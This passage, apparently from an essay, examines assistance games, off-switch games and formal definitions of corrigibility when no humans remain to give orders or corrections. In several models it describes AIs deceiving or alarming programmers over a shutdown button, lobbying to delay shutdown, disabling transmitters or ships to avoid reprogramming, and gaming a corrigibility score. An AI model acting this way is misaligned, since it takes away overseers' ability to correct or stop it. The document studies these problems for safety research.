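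If posthumous interests count, they could count for a lot, because there are so many dead. Suppose a million people once lived on the planet, and keeping their graves frozen makes each of their lives better by 0.001 units of welfare, for a total of 1,000. If the AI could melt the ice and use the water to support 100 new people with a welfare of 5 each, they would add only 500, so total utilitarianism would favour keeping the graves frozen. Some will see this as a reason to give the dead less weight, or none.

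We might owe something to the dead even if we can't harm them. If the AI promised Mira that it would protect the ice, breaking the promise seems wrong whether or not it makes her life go worse. Such a duty depends on what happened while she was alive, so an AI that arrived after her death and promised nothing wouldn't have it.

Some wishes of the dead would also benefit the living. *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a podcast interview, discusses leaving information for a civilisation that might evolve after humanity has died out. Christiano suggests including guidance on how to avoid extinction and a warning about AI alignment, and the hosts' summary adds that a message should leave out engineering hints that would speed up dangerous weapons. Such a message would be hard to find and decipher, since anything left on the Earth's surface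 soon gets buried and the readers wouldn't know any human language. An AI that guarded the message and helped readers understand it would be doing what some humans had wanted. It would also have a reason that Epicurus could accept, because it would be helping readers who were alive.

### Doing the job after the stakeholders have gone

An AI can faithfully carry out its tasks without taking much care of those the tasks are for. In Conitzer's first memoir, the humans keep building bridges and spearing anteaters while the ant colonies collapse. They know nothing about infectious disease, so ignorance might excuse them. In a later memoir, the humans have studied disease in their spare time and quickly identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but they still do only the same jobs as before. As the colonies die, there are fewer bridges to build and fewer predators to kill, so the humans have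 more time to study.

Conitzer suggests that this could result from training an AI on demonstrations of particular actions, or from forbidding it to act on theories that those it serves can't understand. Such restrictions have a purpose. In another memoir, humans with more freedom get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm them and release them next to the colonies in order to spear them. Some ants get eaten as a result. A supervisor who counted only bridges and dead anteaters would be pleased with the humans in all three memoirs.

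Suppose the last ant dies and the humans go on building bridges. If alignment means carrying out the assigned tasks, the humans are as aligned as before. If it means caring for the ants, the humans who identified the fungus failed earlier, when they could perhaps have found a cure and didn't look for one. Extinction doesn't erase that failure, but the humans can no longer correct it. The same is true of an AI that keeps a city's lights on after letting its residents die of a disease it could have treated.

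An AI that carries out the wishes of an extinct people is closer to ordinary alignment than one that looks after deer, because it had principals who gave it a job, and it can do that job well or badly. It is like an executor carrying out a will. But if a drought threatened the herds and only meltwater could save them, a human executor could ask a court to relax the rule about the ice, while the AI would have nobody to ask.

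## Learning human preferences when no human can be observed

An AI might infer what absent people wanted from the evidence they left, as an executor can learn from a dead person's letters and how they kept their house. How well this works depends on where the AI's information about their wishes comes from. *Assistance games*, which model a robot helping a person whose goal it doesn't know, make this dependence explicit.

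A robot that watched someone's morning routine and copied it might wash its own face and then try to drink coffee. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop assistance games, gave this example in an interview with Filan, the host of AXRP. In an assistance game, the robot tries to get the person what they want, so it makes the coffee while they wash.

### How an assistance game works

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the basic version of the game as

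$$M=\langle \mathcal S,\{\mathcal A^H,\mathcal A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of world states, $\mathcal A^H$ and $\mathcal A^R$ are the actions available to the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state after both have acted. The reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ depends on a hidden parameter $\theta \in \Theta$ that represents what the human wants. $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ is the prior probability of each combination of starting state and parameter, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

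At the start, $s_0$ and $\theta$ are drawn at random. The human learns $\theta$, but the robot knows only the prior. At each step, both see the state, act, and see each other's actions. They share the same reward, but the robot doesn't see it, so it can learn about $\theta$ only from the human's actions and the state.

In one example, the human wants some mix of paperclips and staples. The reward for $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is $\theta p+(1-\theta)q$, so if $\theta=1$ only paperclips matter. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot initially treats every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, its average estimate of $\theta$ falls to 1/6. It should then make 90 staples,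 because their expected value is 75, compared with 50 for the even mix. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the robot's output is worth about 66.7.

### Removing the human's actions, then the human's goal

Suppose we shrink $\mathcal A^H$ to a single action, doing nothing. This could represent a person who has died, or one who is too far away to signal. The reward is still defined because $\theta$ still has a value, but the robot can't learn anything about it from the person. Someone who can only be idle is idle whatever they want, and $\theta$ has no effect on how the world changes. After any history $h$ that began in state $s_0$, the robot therefore believes what it believed at the start:

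$$P(\theta\mid h)=P_0(\theta\mid s_0)$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot acting alone, with no more evidence to come, should maximise the reward for its average estimate of $\theta$. In the office example, that average is now 1/2, so the robot makes the even mix, which is worth 50. Making 90 items of either kind alone would be worth only 45. The human's two items were worth almost nothing as office supplies, but the information they gave the robot was worth about 16.7.

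Newer work has made assistance games much larger without removing the need for a human. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a Minecraft-like world with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had around ten or fewer. With that many goals, a robot with a silent human would depend entirely on its prior. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated interactions, but its algorithms learn policies for both the human and the assistant. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) presents evidence that an agent won't learn human preferences unless its environment contains real or simulated humans.

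Now suppose we delete $\theta$ and the reward as well. The remaining states, robot actions and transitions describe what the robot can do but not what it should achieve. No policy is better or worse than any other, so, as with intent alignment, the definition can't be used to determine whether the robot is aligned.

Suppose two uninhabited planets each have a robot with the same prior, and both robots make 50 paperclips and 50 staples. The first planet once had an inhabitant with $\theta=0.1$, for whom 90 staples would have been worth 81, so the robot's output falls short by 31. The second planet never had anyone who wanted office supplies, or anything else, so there is no shortfall. The first robot doesn't know what it should do, but there is no fact about what the second should do, even though its program still contains a prior over what "the human" wants.

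The reward can also stop making sense if it refers to the human. In the original example, the state records how many paperclips and staples the human *owns*. Once the human is dead, we have to decide whether the items left behind still count. A reward that depended on whether someone enjoyed using the staples would be easier to settle, because no one would be left to enjoy them.

### An off switch with nobody to press it

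Uncertainty about $\theta$ can make a robot willing to be switched off, but only if it might learn something by waiting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with three options. It can act at once, bypassing human control, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by announcing its plan and waiting while the human decides whether to let it go ahead or switch it off.

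Suppose an AI on our planet is considering melting the polar ice. Melting it is worth +10 to the inhabitants if they need water, but −20 if they have buried their dead there. The AI assigns these cases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.6\times10-0.4\times20=-2$. An informed human would allow the melting only if the inhabitants need the water, so deferring to that human has an expected value of $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$.

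If nobody is left to answer, the result of deferring depends on what the designers decided silence means. If it means "go", the AI melts the ice and the expected value is −2. If it means "stop", the value is 0. Neither is better than switching off immediately. The table also shows the values when the AI is more confident, with a 0.8 probability that melting is good.

| Chance that melting is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to an informed human | Defer, silence means "go" | Defer, silence means "stop" |
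|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Deferring to an informed human is still better for the more confident AI, worth 8 instead of the 4 it gets from acting alone. If there is no such human, it gains nothing by waiting and should melt the ice, despite a one in five chance of destroying the graves. In general, if the chance that melting is good is $p$, acting is worth $30p-20$, so a lone AI should act if $p$ is above 2/3 and switch off if it is below. When $p$ is near 2/3, a small change in the AI's prior can change whether it should melt the ice.

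Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the reason to defer by how much better it is than the best alternative:

$$\Delta=\mathbb E\big[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a\big]-\max\{\mathbb E[U_a],0\}$$

$U_a$ is the value of the action to the human, and $\pi^H(U_a)$ is the chance that the human allows it. An informed, rational human allows it when $U_a$ is positive and stops it when $U_a$ is negative. If no human responds, the result is the same whatever $U_a$ is, so $\pi^H$ becomes a constant $q$. The first term is then $q\,\mathbb E[U_a]$, which can't exceed the second, so $\Delta$ is never positive. The paper makes the same point about a switch that lightning might trip at random. An off switch is useful to the robot only if whoever presses it knows something about what people want.

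Some humans who are present don't help much either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI can have a reason to disable its switch even when the human is perfectly rational, if each sees only part of the situation. An engineer on Earth who can see only old pictures of the ice might be in that position. Proofs of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown, that build on this game rest on the same assumption about the human.

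### Learning from what people left behind

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose the AI can survey the ice before it acts. If there are graves, the survey finds a marker three times out of four, and if there are none, it finds nothing. The AI melts the ice only if it finds no marker. With the original 0.6 chance that melting is good, this policy has an expected value of $0.6\times10-0.1\times20=4$, because the chance of melting ice that contains graves is only 0.1. That is less than the 6 it could get by asking someone, but more than the 0 it gets by switching off without looking.

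Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). People arrange their homes to suit themselves, so a robot that enters a room can learn about their preferences from how the room looks. If a vase is intact where a careless person would probably have knocked it over, the person who lives there probably cares about vases.

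The algorithm considers everything Alice might have done before the robot arrived. If $s_0$ is the room as the robot finds it, and $\tau$ is a possible sequence of past states and actions that ends in $s_0$, the probability of finding the room like this is

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau\text{ ending in }s_0}p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

The robot looks for the preferences $\theta$ that make the state it observes, $s_0$, most likely. It assumes that Alice usually chooses the better action and is more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. Shah and colleagues tested this method in five small simulated worlds. The robot also received an incomplete instruction, such as to reach a purple door, and combined it with the preferences it had inferred.

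| Test | What the robot could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Vase | An intact vase near Alice's path | Walked around the vase |
| Toy train | An unbroken train moving on its track | Avoided the train and let it run |
| Apples | Two apples in a basket that was empty before | Picked more apples, without any instruction |
| Batteries | One of two batteries gone, train still running | Gave the train the other battery |
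| Distant vase | An intact vase far from Alice's path | Broke the vase |

The robot broke the distant vase because Alice would never have gone near it, so its being intact was no evidence of what she wanted. A robot that avoided changing the room spared this vase but also left the apples on the trees. The algorithm did avoid the distant vase when it wasn't given Alice's starting position, because it then included routes on which she could have broken the vase.

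These results relied on a lot of background knowledge. The researchers told the robot how its world worked and which features of it might matter. The robot also needed a reasonable estimate of how long Alice had been there. If it assumed she'd had a hundred steps to pick apples, the two in the basket suggested that she didn't care much about them. Similarly, an AI that finds a ruined city would need to know whether people had lived there for ten years or a thousand.

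Some preferences leave no trace because nobody had to act on them. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people want in the atmosphere but didn't put there. Their algorithm therefore wouldn't infer that people want it. If people went extinct, an AI that relied on this method might remove the oxygen even while it preserved their vases.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) later made the method more practical in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* by training neural networks to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it, instead of listing every possible past. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, their algorithm could work out how it had got there and reproduce the skill. But they caution that traces can't completely replace supervision. If Bob's room is messy because he has been too busy to clean it, the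 mess doesn't show how tidy he would like it to be.

In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot puts away new objects by looking at where the user has put others. It may also have seen the user's earlier arrangements, which it can use if the room is now empty. Without them, it would have no evidence of that user's preferences in an empty room and would have to rely on what people generally like.

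### A planet with nothing to find

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that Alice cares about vases. If she does, she never breaks one, and if she doesn't, there is a 50 per cent chance that she would have broken the vase by now. Finding it intact raises the probability that she cares to 2/3. If Alice had never entered the room, the vase would be intact either way and the odds would stay even.

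On a planet no human has ever touched, $p(s_0\mid\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$, so the landscape provides no evidence for one human preference over another. This holds even if humans exist elsewhere and care what happens on the planet. If humans have never existed anywhere, there is also no $\theta$ to estimate.

The AI could make serious mistakes if it didn't know that the planet had always been uninhabited. In the survey example, it would find no grave markers, raise its estimated probability that melting was welcome from 0.6 to about 0.86, and melt the ice. It could also wrongly avoid acting. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot that finds an untrodden carpet and reasonably infers that people have avoided walking on it. A robot that reasoned this way on a lifeless planet would find untrodden dust everywhere and might conclude that it should never move.

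Lindner and colleagues describe a related problem. Without information about earlier states, their algorithm could in principle infer a past in which the state never changed and the human did nothing. They didn't find this to be a problem in their experiments. On a lifeless planet, the inference that nothing had changed might be roughly right, but the algorithm would still attribute the lack of change to a human who was happy to leave things alone.

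The AI's own design might be evidence of what somebody wanted. If it has drills and a furnace, its builders probably wanted ore. This evidence could help an AI that has lost contact with Earth, but it couldn't tell from the drills whether its builders would have minded losing the ice. And if the AI had no builder, it would be wrong to infer one from the drills.

### When the absent human had no complete ranking

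So far, we have assumed that the human could rank every pair of outcomes, even if the robot didn't know the ranking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops that assumption. In its version of the game, a person can have several utility functions with no fixed way of trading one off against another. The robot prefers an option only if that option dominates the alternative, for example by being better on every utility function. Otherwise the robot stays undecided and takes no action.

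This changes whether a lone AI melts the ice. When melting had a 0.8 chance of being good, the expected gain from the water was $0.8\times10=8$ and the expected loss over the graves was $0.2\times20=4$. The net expected value was 4, so the AI melted the ice. But if the inhabitants had no way to weigh water against graves, melting the ice is worth $(8,-4)$ and switching off is worth $(0,0)$. Neither option dominates the other, so the AI leaves the ice alone.

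Allowing for incomplete preferences makes the AI more cautious, but it doesn't tell the AI what the inhabitants wanted. Benavoli and colleagues adopt the principle that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. A silent human provides no more of this information if preferences are incomplete than if they are complete. If humans never existed, there are no utility functions to compare, whether preferences are represented by one function or several.

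Taking no action also protects the ice only if it would stay frozen without intervention. If the inhabitants left heaters running under it when they died out, an undecided AI that did nothing would let the ice melt.

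## Corrigibility and shutdown when nobody can give the order

Most definitions of corrigibility involve somebody who gives an order, and removing that person affects each definition differently. Corrigibility appeals to researchers partly because an AI could have it without knowing what people value. For the same reason, it might seem to need people less than other kinds of alignment do. For example, an AI that can't find out what absent people wanted could still accept correction from anyone who turns up.

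### A button and somebody to press it

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) informally defines a corrigible AI by four requirements. The AI tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it builds new agents. On a planet without programmers, every AI meets the second requirement, because there is nobody to deceive. AIs can still differ on the third, since an AI whose off switch has rusted through can either repair it or leave it broken.

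Their formal model has three steps. The AI acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. $U_N$ is a utility function for normal operation, the programmers' first attempt at stating their goals, and $U_S$ is one that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function $U$ that meets five conditions:

1. $U$ gives the AI a reason to shut down if the button is pressed.
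2. It gives the AI no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the AI no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It gives the AI a reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the AI maximises $U_N$.

The simplest combination uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button, and otherwise gives a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down. The hard part is choosing $c$. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button. The AI could cut that chance to 10 per cent by giving up 1 unit of value to mislead them. Leaving them alone is worth $5+0.5c$ and misleading them is worth $8.1+0.1c$, so the AI misleads them if $c$ is below 7.75. If it could instead give up 1 unit to alarm them, raising the chance to 90 per cent, it would do so whenever $c$ was above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that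 an AI with options like these will always mislead the programmers if $c$ is low enough and alarm them if $c$ is high enough. In this simple case, setting $c$ to the most that normal operation could yield, which is 10 here, avoids both problems.

If nobody is there to press the button, the chance of it being pressed is 0 whatever the AI does, so $c$ drops out of the calculation. The AI gets 10 by working normally and 9 by carrying out a pointless deception, so it works normally whether $c$ is 0 or 1,000. Soares and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their formula. An AI that would fight its programmers therefore behaves like one that wouldn't, until programmers arrive. The third condition still matters if the AI can reach the button itself, because a $c$ of 1,000 would give the AI a reason to press it.

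These formal conditions include a button but don't specify who presses it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) makes this explicit by modeling people only as part of the physical world, through $p(w_t,a,w_{t+1})$, the probability that action $a$ turns world state $w_t$ into $w_{t+1}$. The same function covers the weather and falling apples, so an apple landing on the button would correct the AI just as a government pressing it could.

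In Holtman's simulation, an AI runs a car factory for 25 steps. It gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. The reward for an electric car is always 1. People would normally press the button after six steps, but the AI gives up a tenth of its production to lobby for a delay. In one version, the lobbying stops only when the reward for electric cars after the press is set to exactly 2. If the reward is lower, the AI lobbies for a later press, and if it is higher, for an earlier one. If we take the people out, nobody presses the button, and the AI makes petrol cars that nobody needs for all 25 steps without breaking any of the five conditions.

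### People as variables

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include the person's request as a variable in a causal model:

$$D_1\to H\to D_2\to S\to U$$

$D_1$ and $D_2$ are the AI's decisions before and after the request $H$, where $H=0$ means "shut down". $S=0$ means that the AI and any agents it has built have shut down, and $U$ is the human's utility. An AI is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

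- *Obedience:* $P(S=0\mid do(H=0))=1$. If we made the request happen, whatever its cause, the AI would certainly shut down.
- *Vigilance:* the AI ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, carrying on has lower expected utility than shutting down.
- *Caution:* $\mathbb E[U_{S=0}]\ge 0$. Shutting down would do no harm on average, so the AI can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

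Carey and Everitt prove that an AI meeting all three conditions has non-negative expected utility for the human. They also call instructability "a joint property of the agent and human", so an AI has it only relative to a particular person and interaction. Deleting $H$ breaks the causal path, so the model no longer fits their definition of a shutdown problem.

We could instead keep $H$ and suppose that no request ever comes, so $H=1$ always. Obedience is still defined, because it concerns what the AI would do if a request came. But vigilance fails if the AI ever does something worse than shutting down, such as melting the ice over people's graves, because nobody asks it to shut down. A weaker version of the definition requires obedience only to requests that actually occur, and every AI on the planet meets that requirement because none occur.

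The result reverses if the designers treat silence as a request to stop, like the handle that brakes a train when the driver lets go. Then $H=0$ always. Carey and Everitt note that someone who always requests shutdown counts as vigilant. A dead person would therefore be perfectly vigilant, and an obedient AI would have to stop. The results for silence and their application to the dead are inferences from Carey and Everitt's definitions.

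Another definition, *shutdown alignment*, is meant for situations where constant supervision is impractical. An AI meets it if it shuts down whenever that would be better according to the human's utility function, whether or not anyone asks. The definition still works if people have died out, because they once had a utility function. But if the AI can't tell whether they would have wanted it to shut down, it must shut down to be sure of meeting the definition. If humans never existed, there is no human utility function to use.

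For living people, an obedient AI has an advantage over one that merely knows what they want. Carey and Everitt show that a shutdown-aligned AI can obstruct people if their wishes change, whereas an obedient AI with a vigilant overseer serves them at least as well as shutting down would. Once people are extinct, their wishes can no longer change, so this advantage matters only if somebody else might arrive.

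Alexander Turner, in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021), models a human and an AI as players who can change each other's policies. A fixed rule of the environment determines which actions change which policies. The AI's corrigibility by time $n$ is the most information that the human's policy at time $t$ could carry about the AI's policy at $n$:

$$\max_{p(\Pi^H)} I(\pi^H_t;\pi^{AI}_n)$$

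The maximum is over probability distributions on the policies the human could think of. The score would be 3 bits if the human could reliably install any of eight policies, and 0 if nothing they did affected the AI's policy.

Turner calls an AI totally incorrigible if it kills or disables the human before the human can change its policy. The same applies if the environment prevents the human from reaching the AI. So an AI alone on a planet scores 0, even if it would obey the first visitor. If humans never existed, the score is undefined because there are no human policies to take the maximum over, though Turner doesn't discuss that case.

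If the people have died out, the score depends on when we start measuring. Turner admits that an AI could score highly by killing a person just before changing its policy as they had asked. Similarly, an AI whose people died a century ago might count as very corrigible if we measure from their lifetimes, but completely incorrigible if we measure from today. The score also doesn't measure whether people get the changes they want, so an AI that always did the opposite of its instructions could score just as well.

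Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose giving AI models one overriding objective, to empower designated human principals to guide, correct and control them. Harms had also tried to write a formula for this. Let $x$ be the environment, $v$ the principal's values and $v'$ some other possible values, both drawn from a fixed distribution $Q$. The principal's actions are $a$ and $a'$, with outcomes $d$ and $d'$. The principal's power is

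$$\mathbb E_{\substack{v,v'\sim Q\\ a\sim P(A\mid x,v)\\ d\sim P(D\mid x,v',a)}}[v(d)]\;-\;\mathbb E_{\substack{v,v'\sim Q\\ a'\sim P(A\mid x,v')\\ d'\sim P(D\mid x,v',a')}}[v(d')]$$

In the first term, the principal acts on the values $v$ that we use to judge the outcome, while in the second they act on the other values. The difference measures how much it helps the principal to act on their own values. In Harms's example, Queen Alice gives pizza a value of 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50, and orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time. If her servants bring what she orders 70 per cent of the time, her power over her diet is about 31. If they always bring what she orders, her power is about 57. But if they read her body language and bring her favourite regardless of what she orders, her power is 0, because her orders make no difference.

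Harms defined the *empowerment* of an AI's policy $\pi$ as how much it raises the principal's expected power compared with doing nothing, $\pi_0$. To discourage brainwashing, the final measure multiplies this by how similar the principal's values $V$ are under the two policies:

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi)=\text{empowerment}(\pi)\times\text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),P(V\mid\pi_0)\big)$$

If Alice is dead, she does nothing, regardless of her values. The two terms of the power formula are then equal, so every policy scores 0, whether the AI guards her palace or burns it down. Harms doesn't work through this calculation but concedes that the formula doesn't specify how an AI should behave if it believes its principal is dead. An AI that could create a new principal might score higher by doing so. Limiting the objective to designated people would prevent this, but the AI would have no goal once those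 people were dead.

Harms has since advised against using the formula for a different reason. The formula subtracts a term, and an AI could raise its score by making that term very negative. To do this, it would make the world terrible whenever people's actions matched their values, which is most of the time.

### Goals that don't resist correction

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines corrigibility as a property of a goal. The developer first decides which channels are proper ones for changing the AI's goal. A function $\tau(s)$ equals 0 if nobody sent a signal through these channels in state $s$, $1_U$ if a signal changed the goal, and $1_N$ if a signal failed to change it. The goal is corrigible if, in every state, the best actions are the same as they would be if these signals had no effect, so the AI has no reason to avoid correction.

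If $\tau(s)=0$ in every possible state, it makes no difference whether signals work, so every goal counts as corrigible, even covering the plains with copies of the AI. Hudson doesn't state this, but it follows from the definition. But the definition also covers states in the model that the AI will never reach. If a ship overhead sends a proper signal in one possible state, a goal that would have the AI disable the ship fails, even if no ship ever comes. The definition can therefore separate a lone AI's corrigible goals from its other goals only if the model includes somebody who might correct it.

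Hudson also shows how to transform a goal to make it corrigible. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing a task and loses 1 for unplugging its off switch, and a human will try to stop it. Under the original goal, the AI gets 10 points by ignoring the stop request, 9 by unplugging the switch and 0 by obeying. The transformed goal scores each action by what the AI would have got if it could reject corrections without penalty, then adds a small bonus for accepting them. With a bonus of 0.1, going ahead while accepting corrections scores 10.1, ignoring them scores 10, and unplugging the switch scores at most 9.1, so the AI leaves the switch alone and stops when asked.

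Hudson tested agents in a small simulated world where they had to cross tiles that might send a shutdown signal. Only some tiles were proper sources of the signal. The agent with the transformed goal usually disabled only the improper tiles, while the alternatives almost never did. The signals came from the tiles, so no simulated person was needed.

Hudson proves that the transformation doesn't reduce performance while no signal arrives. On a planet without people, no signal ever arrives, so the transformation doesn't restrain the AI at all. An AI whose original goal was to melt the ice would still melt it after being made corrigible. Hudson acknowledges that somebody has to send a correction, and that an AI may do permanent damage before they do.

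Turner has argued that more ordinary goals conflict with corrigibility. He relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent with consistent preferences between gambles acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Suppose an AI can leave the ice alone, melt it or mine the mountains, with utilities of 5, 8 and 3 respectively. Visitors will reprogram it to leave the ice alone unless it first disables their transmitter. It disables the transmitter because it can then melt the ice and get 8 instead of 5. It would accept the correction only if leaving the ice alone already had the highest utility, in which case it wouldn't need correcting.

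For the AI to accept a correction towards any of the three outcomes, it would have to rate them all equally, and then every policy would be optimal. If we instead made every corrected outcome worth more than any uncorrected one, and the visitors were happy to leave the AI alone, it would have a reason to manipulate them into correcting it. The same incentive arose in the shutdown model when $c$ was too high.

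The argument applies to agents that maximise a fixed utility function over final outcomes. Turner has since warned that training a system on a reward doesn't necessarily make it pursue that reward, so real AI systems might not be such agents. Turner also noted that the argument may not fully apply to a reward that depends on how the environment works, as Hudson's transformed reward does. In a world without people, nobody tries to correct the AI, so even an ordinary utility maximiser never has to choose between pursuing its goal and accepting correction.

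### Waiting for a reply

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds on the off-switch game. In this version, the AI defers by waiting for a human to reply ON or OFF. Its total utility is a weighted sum of five terms, $U_A=\sum_{i=1}^5\alpha_iU_i$, with the largest weight on the first:

| Term | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
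| $U_2$, switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise |
| $U_4$, low impact | Leaving a range of other goals as achievable as before |
| $U_5$, the task | Doing the job well |

Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, an AI that maximises $U_A$ in a single round always waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. A multi-round version bounds the chance of failure when the AI has learned the terms imperfectly. In a later workshop paper, Nayebi calls the framework the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. However, that game always includes someone to answer, and in both versions of the proof every wait gets a reply of ON or OFF.

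Let the weights be 1.2, 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01, which satisfy Nayebi's conditions if task values stay between −20 and 20. Suppose the AI could save a herd from a flood, a task worth the maximum of 20, without affecting the switch or other goals. Saving the herd without permission scores $-1.2+0.6+0.2=-0.4$. Waiting for a reply that never comes scores $1.2+0.6=1.8$. The AI therefore waits, and it makes the same choice in every later round. It won't switch itself off either, because that also scores −1 for deference.

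An AI that never receives approval waits forever. This is an inference, since Nayebi doesn't model silence, but it fits Nayebi's remark in an online discussion that waiting automatically satisfies the deference term in each round. Designers could avoid this by deciding how the AI should interpret silence after a time limit, as in the off-switch game with a silent human.

In the same discussion, a reader asked Nayebi to add a ban on killing all humans. Nayebi replied that the low-impact term could protect human survival, among other things. The reader thought this ranked survival too low, because deference and an off switch are pointless without humans. Nayebi answered that survival could go under switch access instead, but that the low-impact term already made it a bad choice to kill everyone while deferring and preserving the switch, because this would remove many future chances to intervene.

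The formula for the low-impact term shows how far this answer goes. It compares the AI's expectations before an action, $b$, with those afterwards, $b'$, for $k$ quantities $u_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$U_4=-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\Big|\mathbb E_b[u_i]-\mathbb E_{b'}[u_i]\Big|$$

Let $u_1$ be 1 if a human is alive who could use the off switch, and 0 otherwise. Killing everyone changes $u_1$ from 1 to 0, for a penalty of $1/k$. This protects humans who already exist. On a planet that never had any, almost nothing the AI does changes $u_1$, so the penalty can't guide its choices. The exception is creating a person, which changes $u_1$ from 0 to 1 and incurs the same penalty as killing the last person alive.

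### Whether an AI can be corrigible by itself

The two AIs described earlier behaved identically on their uninhabited planets for a thousand years. If a ship arrived, one would stop when the crew told it to, and the other would disable the ship. Only some definitions of corrigibility can distinguish between them while both are alone.

| Definition | AI that would obey | AI that would resist | Basis |
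|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, first condition | Passes | Fails | Inferred |
| Carey and Everitt, obedience | Passes | Fails | Inferred |
| Turner's measure | 0 | 0 | Stated, if humans can't reach the AI |
| Harms's measure | 0 | 0 | Inferred |
| Hudson, nobody in the model can send a signal | Passes | Passes | Inferred |
| Hudson, somebody in the model could | Passes | Fails | Inferred |
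| Nayebi, deference | +1 while waiting | +1 while waiting | Inferred |

The definitions that separate the two AIs are dispositional, because they depend on what each AI would do if it received an order. By contrast, *The shutdown problem* calls agents shutdownable if "they shut down when we want them to shut down". If this covers only actual wishes, every AI counts as shutdownable when nobody wants anything.

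The problem with the conditional reading is that we have to say whose order counts. Suppose two ships arrive, one from the company that built the AI and one carrying thieves. Corrigibility towards the company requires the AI not to let the thieves reprogram it. Holtman refers to "authorized parties" for this reason, and Hudson's definition needs proper channels. But if nobody built or sent the AI, neither crew has a better claim to correct it. The AI could be disposed to obey whoever arrives, or whoever transmits on a certain frequency, but neither disposition would make it corrigible by its principal. Something outside the AI has to settle whose correction it should accept, even if the AI can be ready to accept correction on its own.

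Testing a lone AI is also difficult. Carey and Everitt note that the informal definition from 2015 partly concerns what an AI attempts, while their own definition is easier to test because it concerns behaviour. But we can't tell the two AIs apart by their behaviour until a ship arrives, so to test them before then we would have to inspect their internal workings or simulate an order.

Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof describes an agent that idles in a dummy environment and misbehaves only if a given program finishes running. Predicting whether such an agent will misbehave requires predicting whether the program will finish, which no general procedure can do for every program. Engineers can feasibly check a limited number of steps, so they might be able to certify an AI for part of a long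 voyage but not for an unlimited stay on a distant planet.

### When the principal is missing or illegitimate

AI developers have published rules for some of these situations. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that its usual chain of principals has been compromised, for example because someone has stolen the model. It still shouldn't deceive anyone, sabotage anything, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down. The constitution also allows Claude to bring a long task to an orderly close, or seek someone's attention, if no human seems to know the task is still running.

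The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* rank instructions by who gives them. Text from a web page or a tool has no authority by default, so a model shouldn't obey it just because it contains a command. A model working independently should stay within an agreed scope that includes a time to stop, unless an authorised user extends it. It also shouldn't adopt goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown.

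Neither company wrote these rules for a world where everyone has died, but both sets of rules would probably lead the AI to stop. Under OpenAI's rules, the time limit would run out with nobody to extend it. Under Anthropic's, the AI could close down its work after finding that no human knew about it. Unlike many formal definitions, these rules determine what the AI should do in this case, because their designers chose a default in advance.

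### Whether doing nothing is neutral

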